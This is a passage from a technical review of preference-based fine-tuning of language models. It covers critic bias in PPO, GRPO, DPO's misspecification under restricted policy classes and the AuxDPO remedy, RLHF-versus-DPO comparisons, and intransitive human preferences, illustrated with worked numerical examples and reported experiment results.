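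Part of the cause was that the critic was initialised from a reward model, a common practice that InstructGPT also followed. A reward model is trained to score complete responses, and this one gave lower scores to less complete text. The predicted value therefore rose as the response grew, even when the true chance of success did not. These false gains added up over the remaining tokens, so the earliest tokens received the largest advantages. Yuan and colleagues argue that this is why the policy learned to write shorter responses.

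The critic's training target is also a problem. With λ = 0.95, the final reward has a weight of 0.6% in the target for a state 100 tokens before the end of the response, and almost none 1,000 tokens before it, so the critic learns mostly from its own predictions for later text.

VC-PPO first trains the critic on responses from the fixed starting policy. It then uses λ = 1 for the critic's target and a lower λ for the policy's advantages. With a context of 8,000 tokens, this raised the AIME score from 5.6% to 41.9%. The changes affect how the critic trains but leave its size the same, so approximation error does not explain the collapse.

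With the critic's λ fixed at 1, the score was 34.3% when the policy's λ was 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. Accepting a little bias to reduce variance therefore improved the score, unlike in VinePPO's experiments, where responses had at most 1,024 tokens. Yuan and colleagues also report 29.4% for a version without separate values of λ. This appears to be the same run, with λ = 1 for both networks. If so, it does not isolate the harm from training the critic with λ = 0.95.

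Neither set of experiments shows how well critics predict human judgements. Whether a maths answer is correct may depend on a single step, whereas a helpfulness score could change more gradually over a response.

### A bound for a fixed value function

The baseline argument fails when the responses come from a different policy. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, study this case. Their method learns from a fixed set of single responses with ratings, such as a thumbs up or down. It trains a policy π and a value function V(x), which depends only on the prompt, to minimise the average of

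½ × (r(x, y) − V(x) − β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)))².

Let μ be the policy that produced the data. For any policy π, the best value function, V^π(x), is the average of r − β log(π/π_ref) over responses from μ. Proposition 1 of the paper supposes that V is fixed at some other function and that training finds the best policy for it, π_V. If π* is the best policy for the usual objective of reward minus KL penalty, then for every response

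|log(π_V(y | x)/π*(y | x))| ≤ (2/β) × max |(V^(π_V)(x) − V(x)) × (1 − π_V(y′ | x)/μ(y′ | x))|,

where the maximum is over all responses y′. The bound is zero if the value function is exact for π_V, or if the data come from π_V itself. Otherwise, it grows with the error in the value function, with a weaker KL penalty, and with the mismatch between the policy's responses and the data.

Suppose two responses have rewards 1 and 0, μ and the reference policy each choose either response half the time, and β = 1. The best policy chooses the better response 73% of the time. If V is fixed at 0, the trained policy chooses it only 66% of the time, even with unlimited data. The two policies' log probabilities differ by at most 0.24, which is within the bound of 0.35.

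The proposition shows that a value error that would be harmless on average in PPO with λ = 1 can bias training on old data. It does not cover PPO's critic, which makes a prediction for every unfinished response. When Richemond and colleagues restricted the value function to a single value per batch, the trained policy's win rate against the starting model fell from 76.6% to 72.1%, as judged by another language model. The win rate fell to between 55% and 58% when the policy and value function shared a network.

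### Removing the critic

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which keeps PPO's clipped objective but has no critic. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and gives response i the advantage

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − group's mean reward)/(group's standard deviation).

Every token in the response receives this advantage. If one response in a group of four is correct, its tokens each get 1.73 and the tokens in the other three each get −0.58. A useful step in a wrong answer is therefore penalised as much as the mistake that followed it, and this noise must be averaged out over many samples. If all four responses earn the same reward, the group provides no training signal. Nathan Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than other methods, but saves the memory that a critic would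 need. Kazemnejad and colleagues put that memory at 112 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model, including the optimiser's data.

GRPO removes all of the critic's errors, including its approximation error. In the example with two kinds of maths problem, responses that start with algebra get more reward than the group's average on the first kind, so GRPO would favour algebra there. GRPO does not reduce errors in the reward model or enlarge the policy class, so the policy's transfer error remains. In the earlier example with two prompts and one parameter, GRPO would still train the policy to answer A every time.

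The group's statistics also introduce distortions. Including a response's own reward in the mean shrinks the average step without changing its direction, by one eighth in a group of eight. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the relative weight of prompts. In a large group, it multiplies the weight of a prompt that the policy solves 1% of the time by about five, relative to one it solves half the time.

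PPO with a critic can outperform a method without one. With a context of 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO, which keeps the critic, scored 48.8% on AIME and GRPO, which removes it, scored 38.9%, though GRPO was slightly ahead on GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, with 49.4% against 48.8%. VinePPO also outperformed GRPO in its own paper's experiments, so estimating values within a response can be worthwhile if the estimates are good enough.

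Even so, GRPO has become a common starting point for work on reasoning. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes its use for a general-purpose model, and recent papers such as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) and *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) use it with rewards from a verifier. This is weaker evidence about training on human preferences. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that GRPO can also take its rewards from a learned reward model, but a larger group then only gives a more precise estimate of that model's average score, including any errors in the score.

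## Direct preference optimisation when the policy class is too small

DPO does not use a separate reward model. It fits the policy's implicit reward to people's choices. If the policy class is too small to express the true reward, the result is distorted, and DPO can return a policy that is worse than the one it started from, even with unlimited comparisons and perfect training.

### The step that needs every possible policy

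In symbols, the exp(r/β) rule from the three-answer example is as follows, where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses to the prompt x:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

For any policy π, the penalised objective can then be rewritten as

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*).

Only the last term depends on π. It is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the best policy. This step requires a large enough policy class, because training can return π* only if the network can represent it. Rafailov and colleagues state this assumption in their appendix as a "general non-parametric policy class", meaning one that contains every possible distribution over responses.

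Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

In the Bradley-Terry formula, β log Z(x) cancels because it is the same for both responses. This removes the need to compute Z(x), an intractable sum over every possible response. The resulting formula gives the probability of people's choices in terms of π* and the reference policy. DPO replaces π* with the trainable policy and maximises the probability of the recorded choices.

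Rafailov and colleagues also prove that this loses no generality, because every reward function, up to a constant for each prompt, is the implicit reward of some policy. But that policy may not be one that a network of a given size can represent. An 8-billion-parameter model can't set the probabilities of 10^450 responses independently, so its implicit rewards cover only a small part of the possible reward functions.

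When the policy class is too small to contain π*, the best policy under the penalised objective is the member of the class with the lowest KL(π ‖ π*). But the rearranged equation no longer holds for that policy, so fitting the equation to people's choices may produce a different policy.

### DPO as a weighted projection

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* identifies the policy that DPO finds instead. Suppose people choose the first response of a pair with probability p, and the implicit reward predicts q. With unlimited data, the average loss on that pair is

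−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q).

H(p) measures how unpredictable the choices are and doesn't depend on the policy, so DPO minimises the sum of n × KL(p ‖ q) over all pairs, where n is the number of times people compared each pair. Geometrically, it projects the true reward onto the set of implicit rewards that the policy class can express.

If the policy class can express the true reward, every term can be zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise, the best fit trades off errors across pairs, giving more weight to pairs that people compared more often. Collecting more data in the same proportions multiplies every count n by the same factor, so it doesn't change the best fit.

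### Three responses and one parameter

The paper proves that this compromise can be harmful with an example of one prompt and three responses, worth 1, 2 and 0. To make it concrete, suppose the responses are formal, casual and neutral in tone, in that order. The policy's probabilities are proportional to

(e^t, e^−t, 1),

so a single parameter t makes the tone more formal or more casual. The reference policy has t = 0 and gives each response one third.

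Up to a shared constant, the implicit rewards are βt, −βt and 0. The rewards for the formal and casual answers are equally far from the neutral answer's, on opposite sides. The true rewards for both are higher than the neutral answer's, so no value of t fits them.

Now suppose nearly all comparisons are between the formal and neutral answers. The true reward difference between them is 1 and the implicit reward difference is βt, so DPO settles at t = 1/β, or 0.1 when β = 10. The implicit reward then correctly predicts that the formal answer beats the neutral one 73% of the time. But it also predicts that the formal answer beats the casual one 88% of the time, when the true figure is 27%. Held-out comparisons in the same proportions would barely reveal this error.

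Maximising the penalised objective directly within the same class moves t in the opposite direction. For large β, the solution is one natural-gradient step from the reference policy, with step size 1/β. The advantages are 0, 1 and −1, and the features are 1, −1 and 0. Regressing the advantages on the features gives w = −0.5, so t = −0.05. Expected reward rises to 1.017. Without the large-β approximation, the optimum is t = −0.053.

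| Policy at β = 10 | Formal | Casual | Neutral | Expected reward | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DPO, t = 0.1 | 36.7% | 30.1% | 33.2% | 0.968 | 0.935 |
| Best in the class, t = −0.053 | 31.6% | 35.1% | 33.3% | 1.018 | 1.009 |
| Best possible | 33.2% | 36.7% | 30.1% | 1.067 | 1.033 |

DPO makes the best response less likely and the second-best more likely, which reverses people's preference between them. This is worse than likelihood displacement, in which the preferred response still becomes more likely relative to the other. The reversal is also a property of the exact minimum of the DPO loss, so minimising that loss with a different algorithm would not avoid it.

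The best policy in the class scores only about 0.02 below the unrestricted optimum on the penalised objective. DPO scores a further 0.07 lower because a different policy in the class minimises its loss. If the same parameter controlled tone on other prompts, the answers to those prompts would also become more formal, whatever users preferred.

### Changing which pairs people compare

The next table varies only the mix of comparisons and keeps the true rewards and the policy class fixed. Each mix has unlimited, correctly generated choices.

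| Comparisons, with β = 10 | DPO's t | Expected reward | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all formal against neutral | 0.1 | 0.968 | 0.935 |
| Ten formal–neutral for each of the others | 0.04 | 0.987 | 0.982 |
| All three pairs equally often | −0.043 | 1.014 | 1.008 |
| Nearly all formal against casual | −0.05 | 1.017 | 1.009 |
| Nearly all casual against neutral | −0.2 | 1.073 | 0.941 |

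If the other two pairs are equally common, DPO moves the policy in the wrong direction when formal–neutral comparisons exceed about 65% of the total. At exactly that share, the policy does not move. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* gives another example of this outcome, with a more symmetric reward. In the last row, expected reward rises, but the policy moves so far that the penalty outweighs the gain.

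The reference policy gives every response a probability of one third, so poor coverage does not explain these results. But the worst rows depend on comparisons that this policy would be unlikely to produce. If we sampled both responses in each pair independently from the reference policy, the three pairs would be equally common and DPO would improve the policy.

This holds more generally when differences in reward are small. The logistic function σ is then almost a straight line, so DPO's loss is close to a squared error in the difference between two rewards. If the reference policy generates the pairs, minimising that error gives the same w as the natural-gradient regression, so DPO nearly matches the direct solution even though the class is too small. In the table, equal counts give −0.043 instead of −0.05 because the reward differences are large enough for the curvature of σ to affect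 the result.

Comparing all pairs equally often can lower expected reward. Suppose β = 1 and the reference policy has t = 2, which gives the formal, casual and neutral answers probabilities of 87%, 2% and 12%. With equal counts, DPO lowers expected reward from 0.90 to 0.87. If pairs are compared as often as the reference policy would generate them, DPO raises it from 0.90 to 0.93.

Developers have some control over the counts when they collect fresh comparisons of their own model's responses, as Rafailov and colleagues outline. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* is too pessimistic about this case because it treats the counts as beyond the developer's control. Its assumption is more accurate for the common practice of reusing a public dataset, whose responses often come from other models.

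### Auxiliary variables and the null space

The paper's remedy, AuxDPO, adds a trainable offset δ(x, y) to the implicit reward of each judged response. The loss for a pair becomes

−log σ(implicit reward of y_w − implicit reward of y_l + δ(x, y_w) − δ(x, y_l)).

Without any restriction, the offsets could account for all the choices and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore requires that

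the average of δ(x, y) × ∇log π_ref(y | x) = 0,

where the average is over prompts and the reference policy's responses, and ∇log π_ref lists how much each parameter affects the log probability of a response. The offsets that satisfy this condition form the *null space* of a matrix built from these gradients. If such an offset were itself a reward, no small change to the parameters could increase its average. It represents a part of the reward that the policy can't act on.

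In the example, the gradients are 1, −1 and 0, so the formal and casual answers must have equal offsets. The true reward then splits into two parts:

(1, 2, 0) = (−0.5, 0.5, 0) + (1.5, 1.5, 0).

The first part is the implicit reward at t = −0.05 when β = 10. The second is an offset in the null space, which reflects that both distinctive tones are better than a neutral one. The policy can't favour both over the neutral answer, because raising the probability of the formal answer relative to the neutral one lowers that of the casual answer.

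With the offset, the loss can fit all three pairs exactly, and the comparison counts no longer affect the answer. The paper proves that, for large β, AuxDPO's minimum is close to the policy that maximises the penalised true reward within the class.

AuxDPO still needs comparisons that involve the casual answer. If people compared only the formal and neutral answers, any value of t would fit the data with a suitable offset, so the data would not determine the policy's direction. With few comparisons involving the casual answer, AuxDPO reduces the damage from misspecification but becomes more prone to estimation error.

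### Tests on the example and on language models

The paper's simulation of the three-response problem uses two sets of counts. The reported values match β = 1 and exact choice probabilities rather than randomly sampled choices. The simulation also includes two variants of DPO. IPO fits the gap between two responses with a squared loss, and DPOP adds a penalty to keep the preferred response likely.

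| Method | t with counts of 5, 5 and 50 | Expected reward | t with 10 of each | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.40 | 0.895 | −0.43 | 1.17 |
| IPO | 0.10 | 0.969 | −0.10 | 1.03 |
| DPOP | 0.10 | 0.969 | not reported | not reported |
| AuxDPO | −0.50 | 1.199 | −0.50 | 1.20 |

In the first set, 50 of the 60 comparisons are between the formal and neutral answers. With this set, all three existing methods lower the reward below its starting value of 1.

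The language-model experiments use Llama 3.1-8B, Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B. The test sets are RewardBench 2, which has about 1,870 prompts with preferred and rejected responses, and MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions that the researchers turned into pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. They either trained the models on 80% of one of these datasets and tested them on the rest, or trained them on UltraFeedback, a separate collection of about 340,000 general comparisons.

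Accuracy here is how often the trained model scores the preferred response above the rejected one. The table gives the percentage change from the model before training.

| Model and test | Same dataset: DPO | Same dataset: AuxDPO | UltraFeedback: DPO | UltraFeedback: AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B, MMLU-Pro | 57.1 | 63.3 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, RewardBench 2 | 56.0 | 66.7 | 14.3 | 32.4 |
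| Llama 3.2-1B, MMLU-Pro | 39.6 | 45.8 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, RewardBench 2 | 77.2 | 86.4 | 14.1 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, MMLU-Pro | 53.1 | 61.8 | 11.3 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, RewardBench 2 | 55.1 | 65.3 | −8.2 | 18.4 |

AuxDPO beats DPO in all twelve comparisons. However, when Llama 3.2-1B is trained on UltraFeedback and tested on MMLU-Pro, IPO gains 14.6%, slightly more than AuxDPO.

A further test scored the answers that Llama 3.1-8B generated for MMLU-Pro. Its accuracy was 25.4% before training, and after training on UltraFeedback it was 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. DPO lowered accuracy in five of the ten subjects listed, including history and law, while AuxDPO raised it in all ten. AuxDPO's gain of 14 points is surprisingly large for factual questions after training on general preference data. Some of it may come from clearer or more complete answers rather than better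 knowledge, and these scores can't distinguish the two.

The researchers also varied how much of each model they trained, from all the layers down to the last layer or a small adapter. This comes closest to testing the theory, since freezing parameters shrinks the policy class. They report that accuracy generally rose with the share of trainable parameters, but gained little beyond 75%, and that AuxDPO significantly outperformed DPO when very few parameters were trainable. That fits the theory, although freezing layers also changes how training proceeds.

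It is less clear that AuxDPO's advantage in full training comes from correcting misspecification. UltraFeedback contains at most 680,000 judged responses, whereas the largest model has 8 billion parameters. With so many more parameters than responses, the gradients of different responses will usually be linearly independent. The condition then holds exactly on the dataset only if every offset is zero. For the same reason, small changes to the parameters could fit almost any set of reward differences on the judged pairs, so the policy class may not be too small for the training data.

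For large models, AuxDPO therefore enforces the condition only approximately, one batch at a time. It adds a small incentive for non-zero offsets and caps each one at 1. These choices could help training for reasons the theory doesn't cover. The method used about 82 GB of memory on most of the eight GPUs, compared with 29 GB for DPO.

### A local analysis and an ideal comparison

*Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator* (Gopalan, 2025), a summary of a talk on this work, describes the add-on as sufficient to avoid DPO's failures. The proof supports this only for large β, where the policy stays close to the reference policy and linear approximations are accurate. At β = 10 in the example, the probability of any response under the best policy in the class differs from its probability under the reference policy by less than 2 percentage points.

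The approximation is already poor at β = 1. AuxDPO's solution, t = −0.5, earns 1.20, while the policy that maximises the penalised objective has t of about −1.0 and earns 1.42. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. The strength of the penalty at a given β depends on the scale of the rewards, but with rewards of 1, 2 and 0, both values are far below the range where the theory applies.

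DPO's own failure persists at small β. At β = 0.1, comparisons of the formal and neutral answers push t to 10, so the policy almost always gives the formal answer and earns a reward of 1.0, whereas the best policy in the class almost always gives the casual answer and earns nearly 2.

The comparison with two-stage RLHF also assumes that its separate reward model is exact. In that case RLHF can't reduce expected reward below the reference policy's. The reference policy is in the class and has no penalty, so a policy that scores at least as well after the penalty must earn at least as much reward. But a reward model limited to the same tone feature, and trained on the same formal–neutral comparisons, would score the answers 1, −1 and 0. Optimising against it at β = 10 would give t = 0.1, the same as DPO. The two-stage method does better in this example because its reward model comes from a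 richer class than the policy's implicit rewards. If the reward model's class were the more limited one, DPO could do better.

Real training may also fall short of the best policy for its own objective. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. DPO earned more true reward than PPO at every KL divergence they compared, even when PPO optimised the true reward directly. An exact optimiser of the true reward with the same policy class would have earned at least as much as DPO, so PPO's shortfall was optimisation error, and it was larger than any loss DPO suffered from misspecification.

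## Which model is too small: reward model, policy or preference model

In the example with formal, casual and neutral answers, two-stage RLHF did better than DPO because its reward model came from a richer class than the policy's implicit rewards. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* compares the methods for every combination of reward and policy class. It assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect training, so any difference between their results comes from approximation error. It also covers *online DPO*, which repeatedly draws new pairs of responses from the current policy and collects judgements of them.

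### Four combinations

The short, medium and long answers with features [1, 0], [½, ½] and [0, 1] can illustrate all four combinations. Suppose the short and long answers are each worth 12 and the medium answer is worth 0. Let β = 1, and let the reference policy give each answer probability ⅓.

A tabular class can represent any reward or policy. In a linear class, as before, the medium answer's reward or log probability must be midway between those of the other two answers. As in the paper's version, the linear policy can make the short answer at most e⁴ (about 55) times as likely as the long one, or the reverse. The reference policy generates the pairs for RLHF and ordinary DPO. The next table gives the expected reward minus the penalty; this value is 8 for the reference policy.

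| Reward model | Policy | RLHF | DPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | Table | 11.59 | 11.59 | 11.59 |
| Table | Linear | 9.93 | 8 | 8 |
| Linear | Table | 8 | 11.59 | 11.59 |
| Linear | Linear | 8 | 8 | 8 |

When both classes are large enough, all three methods return the best possible policy.

When only the policy class is too small, RLHF can never do worse than DPO, because it maximises the true objective within the class. Here the policy cannot favour both good answers over the medium one, but it can make the medium answer rarer by strongly favouring one good answer. The best policy in the class gives one good answer 87%, the medium answer 12% and the other good answer 2%. DPO instead stays at the reference policy, because comparisons of short with medium push its single parameter one way and comparisons of long with medium push it equally far the other way.

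Online sampling does not help in this example. The paper proves this for PILAF, a sampler that mixes two kinds of response pairs. In the first kind, both responses come from the current policy. In the second, one response comes from a version of the policy further from the reference policy, and the other from a version closer to it. With PILAF, the gradient of online DPO's loss approximates the gradient of the true objective only when the errors in the implicit reward are small, and a reward difference of 12 is far outside that range.

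RLHF's advantage here also depends on large rewards. If the good answers had rewards below 3, the penalty for committing to one would outweigh the gain, and DPO would lose nothing by staying at the reference policy. The result further assumes an exact optimiser. Because the two good answers are interchangeable, the true objective's gradient is zero at the reference policy, and only sampling noise would move a policy-gradient run away from it.

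When only the reward class is too small, DPO never does worse than RLHF. In an example with three answers, the best linear reward gives them all the same score, so RLHF returns the reference policy, while DPO fits every choice exactly.

When the reward model class and the policy class are both too small but equivalent, the reward model can represent exactly the implicit rewards of the policies in the policy class. RLHF and DPO then minimise the same loss over the same functions and find the same reward. DPO's policy is optimal for that reward, so training a separate reward model leads to the same policy.

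Online DPO can still do better than RLHF and ordinary DPO. Suppose the short answer is worth 24 instead of 12. RLHF and ordinary DPO make the short answer 4.5 times as likely as the long one and earn an expected reward of 15.8. Online DPO raises this ratio to the limit of 55 and earns 21.0. The comparison of long with medium holds ordinary DPO back, because people prefer the long answer but any linear policy that favours the short answer must rank medium above long. Once the online policy has shifted towards the short answer, it rarely generates that pair, so the conflict matters less. This example favours online DPO because only online DPO receives new judgements. RLHF could gain the same benefit by refitting its reward model to judgements of the current policy's responses.

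If neither class contains its target and one class is larger than the other, either method can win. The paper proves this with constructed examples, some with very small differences. In one, RLHF has the richer reward class but loses by about 0.000005 in reward minus penalty. In another, RLHF wins 0.729 to 0.667 with a reward class whose single function happens to break the tie between two equally good answers.

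### What a DPO policy must represent

The four combinations do not show which class is more likely to be too small. The paper argues that a policy has the harder target when it generates text token by token. The reward model needs to score only complete responses. The best policy needs a value q for every unfinished response, which depends on how the response might continue:

- q = r if the response is complete
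- q = β log E[exp(q′/β)] otherwise, where q′ is the value after one more token and E is the average over the reference policy's next tokens.

The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each next token by exp(q/β) and rescales. Suppose a correct solution earns 3 and a wrong one 0, with β = 1. After an algebraic opening, the reference policy finishes correctly 90% of the time. After trial and error, it does so 10% of the time. The two values are

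log(0.9e³ + 0.1) = 2.90 and log(0.1e³ + 0.9) = 1.07.

A reward model only has to distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones, but DPO's policy must also reflect how often the reference policy would reach a correct solution from each opening. If the reference policy were better at trial and error, the value 1.07 would rise even with the same reward.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. A logarithm or an exponential converts between next-token probabilities and values such as q, but computing either one from a reward requires solving a reinforcement-learning problem. Fitting a policy directly to comparisons therefore means learning the solution to that problem from the comparisons alone.

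However, a more complex target may still lie within the policy class. RLHF's policy network must represent the same best policy as DPO's, but RLHF can train its network on as many reward-model scores as it needs, while DPO has only the human comparisons.

### Sparse rewards

The paper shows the effect on data requirements with a task in which every response has two tokens. Each token has d features, but only k of them affect the reward of the first token. A reward model can exploit this by setting most of its weights to zero. For DPO, the first token's weights must also account for the value of the second token, which can depend on all d features. With n comparisons, the mean squared errors in reward differences are of the order

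k log d / n for the reward model, and d / n for DPO.

Both classes contain their targets, so this gap is estimation error, although the paper calls limited data an "implicit" form of misspecification.

The gap may be modest in practice. The paper cites work by Yao and colleagues in which an effective reward model used between 4.2% and 7.5% of its features. For LLaMA 7B, which has 4,096 features, this would make d 1.6 to 2.9 times as large as k log d, ignoring constants.

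The rate k log d / n also requires an estimator that searches for the best set of k features, which is impractical when d is large. For a practical estimator that penalises the total size of the weights, the paper proves only √(k log d / n). Its proof that DPO cannot beat d / n holds only when n is at least of order d², or about 17 million comparisons for 4,096 features. At that size and with 5% of the features in use, the guarantee for the practical estimator is about 40 times weaker than the one for DPO. The practical estimator's actual error could be much smaller than its guarantee, but the theorem does not establish that a practical reward model beats DPO. The theorem also assumes that the second token's weights are already known, and it does not extend directly to longer responses.

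### Experiments with restricted networks

To test the four combinations, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on 5,000 examples from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. An existing harmlessness classifier served as both the true reward and the strong reward model. The weak reward model was a copy of the fine-tuned language model in which they trained only the last block and a new output layer. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its blocks. Each experiment compared RLHF with online DPO and used three random seeds.

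The results agreed with the theory. RLHF did better when only the policy was weak, and online DPO did better when only the reward model was weak. Online DPO also did better when both were weak, and the researchers attribute this to a particularly poor reward model. When both were strong, RLHF's advantage grew as the factor multiplying the rewards rose from 0.4 to 1 to 4, as expected if online DPO approximates the true objective less accurately when rewards are large.

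Besides differing in class from the strong reward model, the weak one learned from a finite set of comparisons, whereas the strong one was correct by construction. The weak model's errors therefore combine approximation error and estimation error. In a further experiment that concerned estimation error more directly, the researchers trained reward models and DPO policies on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons of either safety or overall quality. As the number of comparisons fell, the reward models outperformed the policies' implicit rewards on both safety and overall quality.

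Since these experiments are small, the researchers also cite larger studies. Xu and colleagues found that RLHF beat DPO on LLaMA models when the reward signal was perfect. Ivison and colleagues found that RLHF could beat DPO with a good reward model. Both results fit the theory, but neither study measured whether a class contained its target. The researchers also count Rafailov and colleagues' film-review experiment as a case of a weak reward model, although DPO beat PPO there even when PPO used the true reward.

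### When judging is simpler than generating

Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO give the same policy when the reward and policy classes are equivalent and the policy class contains the optimum. Yet methods that train a reward model and then sample from the policy usually do better in practice. This is puzzling because the reward model contains no information about human preferences beyond the comparisons it was trained on.

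They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts using an offline and an online method, with the same starting model, comparisons, optimiser and hyperparameters. The offline method applied DPO to the human comparisons. The online method trained a reward model on those comparisons, used it to rank 25 sampled summaries per prompt, and applied DPO to the best and worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online method's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and this gap stayed roughly constant when they used only a fraction of the data. A round of online training even improved a policy already trained with offline DPO.

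Swamy and colleagues attribute the difference to a *generation-verification gap*, which exists when judging a response is simpler than producing a good one. In a maze, for example, a reward model only has to check that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy must choose the right direction at every junction. If networks need fewer comparisons to learn simpler functions, the reward model will become accurate sooner. Reinforcement learning then only has to search policies that are optimal for some simple reward.

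This explanation also concerns estimation error. The two networks can represent equivalent functions, and Swamy and colleagues expect the gap to disappear with unlimited comparisons.

Two experiments tested the explanation on tasks in which judging should be about as hard as generating. When summaries had only two words, online training improved the win rate by at most about 1 point. When the reward was ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a human-written summary, online training brought no improvement. Both results fit the explanation, but they could have other causes. Online training would also bring no improvement if the reward model had failed to learn ROUGE-L. In the two-word experiment, GPT-4o wrote the training summaries, so the source of the data changed as well as the length.

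They give further evidence that judging summaries is simple. Reward models much smaller than the policy chose the best of several summaries nearly as well as reward models of the policy's size, and much larger ones did no better. Gao and colleagues found a clear benefit from larger reward models, so this result may not extend to other tasks or to stronger optimisation.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that a policy can recognise correct answers even if it cannot generate them. This is the strongest objection to the claim that DPO's implicit reward is less accurate because the policy must also learn to generate, since that claim implies that a policy unable to generate correct answers should be poor at recognising them. To score every correct answer at least δ above every wrong one, a policy need not raise the total probability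 of correct answers by more than a factor of exp(δ/β), which is about 20 when β = 0.1 and δ = 0.3. If correct answers began with a total probability of one in a billion, the implicit reward could rank them all above the wrong ones while their total probability rose to no more than about one in 50 million.

The theorem concerns probability distributions in general and does not show that a network of limited size can represent a suitable one. An experiment shows that Pythia-1B can do so for at least one hard task. Each prompt described a graph, and a correct response was a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such routes are easy to check but generally hard to find. On new graphs, the policy's implicit reward was higher for the correct response in 99.3% of pairs, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model, but the policy generated no correct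 routes.

Razin and colleagues instead argue that implicit rewards are often less accurate because they are sensitive to the exact tokens in a response. An ordinary reward model depends more on the network's internal representation of the whole response, so it treats responses with similar meanings more alike.

The objection weakens one part of Swamy and colleagues' account. They found that implicit rewards were less accurate on held-out comparisons, and attributed this to the greater difficulty of learning to generate. But ranking responses correctly is not the purpose of DPO. The model in the Hamiltonian experiment was useless as a policy, which is consistent with the claim that generating well is harder than judging well.

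### When choices do not follow a reward

The reward and policy classes can be too small, but the preference model, which links rewards to choices, can also be wrong. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of misspecification. In the first, the reward class does not contain the true reward. In the second, no reward explains the choices under the assumed preference model, so enlarging the reward model can't help.

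Bradley-Terry implies that if people usually prefer A to B and B to C, they also usually prefer A to C. This can fail even when every individual is consistent. Suppose three equally large groups of people rank three responses as follows:

- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B.

Two thirds of people might prefer response A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. If all three pairs are equally common, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives the responses equal rewards and predicts a 50/50 split on every pair.

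Missing comparisons do more harm. If people compare only A with B and B with C, Bradley-Terry fits both pairs exactly by setting A's reward 0.69 above B's and B's 0.69 above C's. It then predicts that 80% of people prefer A to C, but only 33% do. At β = 1, the trained policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 57%, 29% and 14%. Neither a larger reward model nor more comparisons of the same two pairs would reveal the mistake.

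A more general preference model takes both responses as input and predicts the choice without scoring each response. It can represent the cycle, but it no longer identifies a best response, so training needs a different goal. One option is to find a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In this example, that policy chooses each response one third of the time.

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) keep a score but change its meaning. In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, they treat a choice as a judgement of how far each response falls short of the alternatives. They report consistent gains on mathematical reasoning and human preference datasets. These gains alone do not show that their model describes human choices more accurately.

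### Variance-reduced preference optimisation

Ye and colleagues keep the simple reward model and use a more flexible one to make its training more stable. Their method, variance-reduced preference optimisation (VRPO), first trains an auxiliary preference model on the human comparisons. This model can be a general preference model or a larger reward model. VRPO then trains the main reward model, or a DPO policy, with the loss

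loss on the human choices − loss on the auxiliary model's predictions for the same pairs + loss on its predictions for new pairs from the reference policy.

If the reference policy also generated the original pairs, the last two terms cancel on average. They matter because the original pairs are a limited sample, while the reference policy can generate as many new pairs as needed.

Suppose 30 comparisons happen to include 15 of A with B, 9 of B with C and 6 of C with A, and that the first response named in each pair wins two thirds of the time. Ordinary training scores A 0.28 above B and 0.30 above C, only because the counts are uneven. At β = 0.1, the policy then gives A about 90% of the probability. VRPO gives all three responses equal scores if the auxiliary model has learned the correct two-thirds probabilities and the reference policy generates all three pairs equally often.

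VRPO has thus removed an estimation error, but the approximation error remains because equal scores still predict 50% for every pair. With unlimited data, VRPO and ordinary training reach the same solution. Ye and colleagues prove that VRPO reduces variance and regret when the main model is misspecified, but has no advantage in large samples when the model is correctly specified. A correctly specified model fits every pair with the same parameters, so it hardly matters which pairs the sample includes.

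To use VRPO, developers also need to know which policy generated the comparisons. For a public dataset, they may have to estimate it, and if the estimate is wrong, the last two terms no longer cancel. On Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, VRPO's responses won between 53% and 98% of comparisons against nine other methods, so its advantage over the strongest of them was small.

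## Training on responses and prompts that humans never judged

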